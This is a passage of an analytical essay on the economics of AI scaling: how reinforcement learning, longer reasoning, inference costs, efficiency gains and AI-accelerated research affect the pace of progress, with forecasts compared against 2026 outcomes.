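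Answers that lengthen during training would have that effect. Ord noted in reply that the answers of DeepSeek's R1 lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from 500 tokens to about 9,000. If compute per step grows at that rate, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which alone would halve the slope. The commenter guessed that matching the gain from a GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, instead of a million, and less if developers controlled the length of answers.

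Meta has since done something like this by penalizing long reasoning during training. On AIME and some other tests, Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further as its answers lengthened again. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't always require more reasoning than before. Meta's description gives no figure for the reduction in tokens.

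Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer output accounts for much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, but doubts the factor of 10,000. Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts that had no numbers on the compute axis and covered only one company's models. Algorithms have probably also improved since then. In the comparison by Khatri's team, their recipe had more than twice the slope of an older standard method, a difference as large as the one Ord measured between training and longer reasoning.

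Ord's figure therefore describes o1 and o3 reasonably well but is a weak basis for predicting later models. The 2026 results from Microsoft and Meta show that the gains continued, but they count training steps instead of operations, so they can't be used to update his figure. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expected companies to return to a mixture of pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning once the gains that needed little compute ran out. OpenAI's faster progress in pretraining since February 2026 is consistent with that.

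### One bill for training, another for every answer

A developer pays for pretraining and reinforcement learning once and can spread the cost over every use of the model. If training costs $100 million and the model answers 10 billion questions, training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. If a short answer costs 0.1 cents in compute, reasoning for 30 times as long costs 3 cents. If the model answers ten times as many questions, the training cost falls to 0.1 cents per answer, but the longer reasoning still costs 3 cents per answer.

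Ord therefore doubts that companies can keep scaling up reasoning as they did training. Many consumers pay less than a dollar a day, and he thinks most would not pay more than ten, so they would not pay a thousand times more per question. A commenter replied that a model is worth more if it can finish longer tasks. This argument is more convincing for a company that would otherwise pay an engineer than for someone with a monthly subscription.

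A company may also need to pay for some reasoning only once. Tom Cunningham commented on LessWrong that when the same problems recur, a company can store the answers or train the next model on them. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) similarly distinguishes reasoning done for users outside the lab from reasoning done inside it as part of training, which is a one-off cost like the rest of training.

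### What a task costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated costs from a METR chart that related spending to the length of software task a model could complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a person. Ord divided the cost by that time to get an hourly rate and compared it with about $120 an hour for a human engineer.

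At the task length where each model was cheapest per hour, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40. Hourly costs rose steeply near the longest tasks each model could do, to $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3, whose limit was about an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflected unsustainable spending.

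Ord acknowledges that the figures for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR estimated their prices from those of o1. The method can also overstate the cost of a typical task. It divides the budget by that task's length, but a budget large enough to reach a given limit has to cover the most expensive tasks that count towards it.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that a model may use more tokens because it is doing larger tasks, not because it has become less efficient. Paying a person to do an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as paying them to do a one-hour task. If a model's cost also rises eightfold, it is as affordable as before relative to human labour. AI moves closer to being uneconomical only if its cost rises as a share of the human cost. Redwood suspected that most progress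 in 2025 didn't come from such a rise, but it didn't measure this and illustrated the argument with invented data.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Its higher price per token offset part of that saving, so the cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to about five a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend at a factor of five to ten a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found rapid falls in the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It notes, however, that much of the progress in top scores has required more expensive models.

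If prices keep falling at the rate Epoch AI measured, an ability that at first cost a thousand times as much per answer would return to the original price in three to four years. Epoch AI warns that the decline could slow, because a model may need a minimum size to be generally capable. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so users may see a smaller fall in cost than the one measured.

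## Falling costs and the pace of progress

The cost of training has fallen along with the cost of answers. If the compute exponent is one sixth, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. How long that takes depends on how quickly developers can increase their **effective compute**, which is the compute they use multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. For example, if a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, each operation counts as three.

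Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of $G$ each year. With a compute exponent of $\gamma$, the reducible loss halves every

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\gamma \ln G} \text{ years}$$

For $\gamma = 1/6$ and $G = 12$, this is 1.67 years, or about 20 months. Each halving takes 64 times as much effective compute as the last, but a developer whose effective compute grows 12-fold a year still reaches each one at regular intervals. Progress per year can therefore be fast even when returns per operation are poor, although each halving removes fewer nats than the last.

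*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the estimates behind the factor of 12. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and in 2024 Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that pretraining efficiency triples each year. In February 2026 Ho estimated that efficiency across all stages of training combined grows tenfold a year. The table shows how the halving time changes with these rates.

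| Yearly growth in compute × efficiency | Effective compute | Time to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 | 12-fold | 20 months |
| 5 × 10 | 50-fold | 13 months |
| 4 × 1 (efficiency stops improving) | 4-fold | 3 years |
| 1 × 3 (compute stops growing) | 3-fold | 3.8 years |
| Any combination that gives 2 | 2-fold | 6 years |

The second row is too optimistic as a forecast of loss, because the tenfold figure includes reinforcement learning and other methods that raise ability without lowering the pretraining loss. The forecast also depends on the exponent. With the value of 0.093 that the MIT experiments gave for a modern transformer, 12-fold growth would halve the reducible loss in three years instead of 20 months.

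OpenAI's published losses show that developers don't always follow this schedule. If the irreducible loss on its test code is 0.6 nats, 12-fold growth in effective compute should have lowered GPT-4o's loss by about 0.10 nats in the first year. The loss of OpenAI's models actually fell by 0.022 nats a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 nats a year since. The formula gives the pace a developer could reach by putting all its growth in effective compute into pretraining.

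### Spending, chips and power

Effective compute is the product of the money a developer spends, the operations each dollar buys and the efficiency of the methods. The limits on the first two are fairly easy to calculate.

Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor counts every two years, is a rough guide to hardware progress and amounts to a factor of 1.4 a year. If operations per dollar improve at that pace, training compute can grow 4.5-fold a year only if spending on the largest runs more than triples each year. Starting from $100 million today, the cost of such a run would reach about $33 billion in five years and more than $10 trillion in ten. Spending on that scale can't continue for long, however good the returns are.

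The same calculation applies to electricity. Lu (2025) estimates in *The Race to Efficiency* that training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips may have drawn 16 megawatts at its peak. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and the energy efficiency of chips also improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, a training run five years later would need about 5 gigawatts.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have. According to Cunningham's team, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest run grew 4.5-fold a year, its share of that capacity would double every 2.2 years, and its developer would also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Once that share could rise no further, the largest run could grow only as fast as total capacity. If efficiency still tripled each year, the halving time would lengthen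 from 20 months to about 22. A shortage of chips would have to be much more severe to stop progress by itself.

Revenue pays for some of the growth in spending. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue typically grows about threefold a year, close to the growth in spending that the example requires. But they note that outside investors still finance most of the companies' spending, so it depends on what those investors expect.

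Local opposition also limits construction. It led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Cunningham's team adds that, in the longer term, the economy may not grow fast enough to keep financing larger runs.

### Where the gains in efficiency came from

As the growth in spending slows, more of the progress has to come from efficiency. In 2024, Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Studies of this kind usually infer efficiency gains from the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, so they don't identify the inventions responsible.

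*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT study, removed well-known inventions from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the inventions each saved less than half the compute. Their benefits also overlapped, so together they made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

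Most of the missing gains seem to appear only at larger scale. When the team trained both types of network to a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute. At 2.5 nats it needed 29 times. This happens whenever a new method has a steeper curve. If the old method's reducible loss falls as $C^{-a}$ and the new one's as $C^{-b}$, the factor by which the new method saves compute grows as

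$$C^{\,b/a - 1}$$

With exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, for example, using 100 times the compute makes the saving ten times larger.

The team extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla's better split between model size and data for 3.7, and the remaining inventions for about 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would also change the result considerably. The 3,360-fold gain still explains most of the 22,000-fold estimate without the need for many undiscovered inventions.

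On this account, some apparent progress in algorithms comes from using them with more compute, so the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute appear to gain about 63% in efficiency a year relative to LSTMs, but they show no yearly gain relative to ordinary transformers because their advantage over those stays constant at twofold.

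The first table's row for fixed compute is therefore probably too optimistic. Cunningham's team reports the MIT team's estimates that pretraining efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year once compute stopped growing, halving the reducible loss would take about ten years. Cunningham's team also mentions a more hopeful possibility, that researchers have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow, and might find other kinds if compute were fixed.

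Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, divided the gains differently. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to carefully filtered scrapes of the whole web. They couldn't compare losses fairly across different training texts, so they scored the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks.

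At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a newer model recipe helped about as much with old data as with new. Their product is a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the estimate of threefold a year, as expected if the gains grow with scale.

Patel and Han point out that much of the work on models made large training runs possible, by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory, and a comparison at a small budget misses that benefit. Data quality may also matter less to a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text too. Training Chinchilla took about 59,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest budget, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 could be quite different at that scale. If most of the improvement has come from data, however,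 progress in pretraining depends heavily on how well synthetic text can replace new writing.

### The case for repeated efficiency doublings

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the flat curves. It treats the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", the work a model's design implies, regardless of the hardware. The energy needed for that work depends on the chips, the precision of the arithmetic, the design of the network and how fully the system uses its chips. A developer can therefore get the same improvement from the same logical compute while using less energy.

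Suppose a developer uses the same amount of energy every year, starts with one year's worth of compute and doubles its efficiency $d$ times a year. Adding up the compute over $t$ years gives Lu's formula for the share of the reducible loss that remains:

$$X(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{dt} - 1}{d \ln 2}\right)^{-\gamma}$$

With a compute exponent of one sixth, the time needed to halve the reducible loss is:

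| Efficiency doubles | Time to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|
| Never | 63 years |
| Every two years, as in Moore's law | 9.0 years |
| Every 16 months | 6.8 years |
| Every 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 3.9 years |
| Every six months | 3.2 years |

The 16-month rate was measured for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. Lu also reports that the price of running a model at GPT-3.5's level on a knowledge test fell more than 280-fold in two years, which means it halved about four times a year. As he says, the two figures aren't comparable, because the first concerns training and the second concerns the cost of answers.

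In his 2025 paper, Lu calculated that reducing the loss by 32% without efficiency gains would take about 3,000 times the GPU capacity or training time. That figure assumes a scaling law with an exponent of 0.048 and no irreducible loss. With an exponent of one sixth, cutting the reducible loss by the same percentage would take only ten times the compute.

Lu calls repeated doublings "not optional". That is true for a developer with a fixed budget, but much of the progress so far has come from larger budgets. His argument gets stronger as spending, chips and power reach their limits. It doesn't show that the doublings will continue, because developers may need an improvement and not find it.

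### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives reasons to expect research to slow down. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence that very fast growth would last, and points out that rapid growth often doesn't. For example, in 1960, when world population growth was accelerating, one model predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

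Thorstad's main argument is that researchers find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad says machine researchers wouldn't avoid this, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself, and whoever works on it will use up the easy discoveries.

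Chips kept improving for decades because companies increased research effort enough to make up for its falling productivity. If AI can supply a similar increase in effort, progress could continue without slowing even if ideas become much harder to find.

Thorstad's second concern is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of an algorithm's work could run infinitely fast, the remaining tenth would still limit the overall speed-up to tenfold. Improving hardware also requires mining materials, building factories and generating power, and nobody is likely to suddenly make all of that thousands of times faster.

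He also cites a study in which exponentially more compute brought only linear gains over time in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. This resembles the flatness of the scaling laws, but whether the gains are linear depends on the unit used to measure them. On the Elo scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so if a program gains the same number of points each year, its odds of winning grow exponentially.

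Thorstad accepts that research may go quickly for a while. He argues persuasively against growth that stays explosive over many orders of magnitude. His argument gives much weaker reason to expect a slowdown in the next few years, because he doesn't estimate how fast returns diminish in AI research.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Cunningham's team tries to estimate that rate with a model economists use for research in general. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms and $R$ the effort that goes into improving them, from people, AI systems and experiments:

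$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If effort stays constant, the percentage growth of $A$ declines. It stays steady only if effort grows too, and the ratio of the two growth rates is then the return to research:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of effort}}$$

Now suppose better AI adds to the effort, so that $R$ grows as $A^{s}$. Substituting this into the equation gives a percentage growth rate proportional to

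$$A^{\beta(rs - 1)}$$

If $rs$ is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips. Below 1, progress slows down unless people or chips are added. In the simplest case, AI does all the research and doubling its efficiency doubles the effective number of researchers. Then $s$ is 1, and everything depends on whether $r$ is above or below one. (This is the equation used earlier to test Benthall's argument, with $q$ equal to $\beta(1 - rs)$.)

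Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To estimate $s$, they use Epoch's capability index, on which tripling effective compute adds about seven points. For $s$ to reach 1, each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, while the speed-up its engineers reported from using them rose from roughly nothing to fourfold. That is about 9% per point, which makes $s$ about 0.56.

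With $r$ at 1, the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration. But this conclusion depends on the estimate of efficiency growth. In the table, only the yearly gain in efficiency varies. The 9% figure and the threefold growth in effort stay the same, and $\beta$ is assumed to be 1.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research, $r$ | Strength of the loop, $rs$ | Time for each doubling of efficiency, relative to the one before |
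|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (MIT estimate, small scale) | 0.37 | 0.21 | 1.73 |
| 2.5-fold (MIT estimate, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.44 |
| 3-fold (Epoch, 2024) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.35 |
| 10-fold (Ho, 2026) | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.88 |

In the last row, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and efficiency would become infinite after about two and a half years. A shortage of compute or some other obstacle would slow progress before then. The tenfold estimate also covers more than pretraining, and research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower $r$. The engineers' self-reported fourfold speed-up is probably too high as well, and a lower figure would reduce $s$.

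So the calibration doesn't settle the question. Cunningham's team considers it very rough and expects $s$ to rise as models become more useful to researchers. It also warns that a loop above 1 may not stay there. If AI speeds up only some parts of the work, such as making existing code run faster, progress comes in a spurt that ends when those parts have little room left for improvement. For instance, a program that already uses 50% of its chips' capacity can at most double its speed.

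### Experiments as a bottleneck

New ideas for training usually need testing, and the tests use a lot of compute. In 2024, final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute, and experiments used most of the rest. If a project takes ten weeks and four of them are spent waiting for experiments, AI that did all the other work instantly would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Economists have tried to measure how far additional researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

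Choosing better experiments is one way round the shortage. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote the code for every model, so coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems, at least two on each, and the best human attempt set the standard.

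The best of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per run. The 95% interval for this multiplier is wide (1.15 to 4.37) but entirely above 1, which would mean no saving. For this kind of work, using the model is like having more than twice as many chips for experiments. The multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

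Final scores have not accelerated in this way and have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The two measures can diverge because extra experiments bring diminishing returns. When the curve of score against compute is flat, improving the score even slightly through compute alone takes many times as much of it. A laboratory short of chips does benefit from the compute saved, but a doubling every three months greatly overstates how fast research quality is improving.

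*TasteVal* also gives each model its problem, so it doesn't test how well models choose one. Models still do worse than people at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models propose research based on papers available in 2025, then compared over 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Matching published work is an imperfect test, since a good idea might be one that nobody else had.

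The most direct evidence on the whole loop comes from inside Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If effective compute also grew twice as fast, the 20-month halving time would fall to ten months.

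According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A 1.7-fold speed-up also doesn't show that $rs$ is above 1, because Anthropic was also adding chips and staff. Even so, Lifland's team now expects an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

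### Time horizons and forecasts

Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that consistently rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, is a candidate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

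If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a tenfold yearly rise in the horizon is almost proportional to it, with an exponent of 0.93. Under the earlier model of compounding errors, the horizon would grow only 1.5-fold a year if errors per step fell as slowly as the reducible loss. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the ability to correct mistakes probably explain the difference.

The exponent of 0.93 depends on how fast compute is assumed to grow, so it isn't a measured return to compute. It is 0.59 if effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and 1.54 if one counts only physical compute, growing 4.5-fold. METR plots the horizon against time, and over the same period compute, data and spending all grew and algorithms improved, so the trend can't separate their effects. The horizon also doesn't measure how much each task costs.

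Forecasters mostly failed to foresee the pace. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
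| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low even though he had been more optimistic than most. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

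One of Todd's explanations is that early in 2025 he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose the odds of solving a problem double every three months. A model that has just gone from 2% to 4% will reach about 40% a year later, but someone who adds two percentage points a quarter will predict 12%. Forecasters also didn't know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

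These results count against the prediction that rising costs would slow AI down by 2026. They don't show that the returns to compute were better than the scaling laws imply, because a forecaster could have the right exponent and still underestimate how much companies would spend or how quickly their methods would improve. The revenue figures suggest that customers found AI worth paying for. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

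The fastest progress has also come where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted with reinforcement learning, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR's newer tests show a similar pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed no new AI evaluations that METR's staff judged useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
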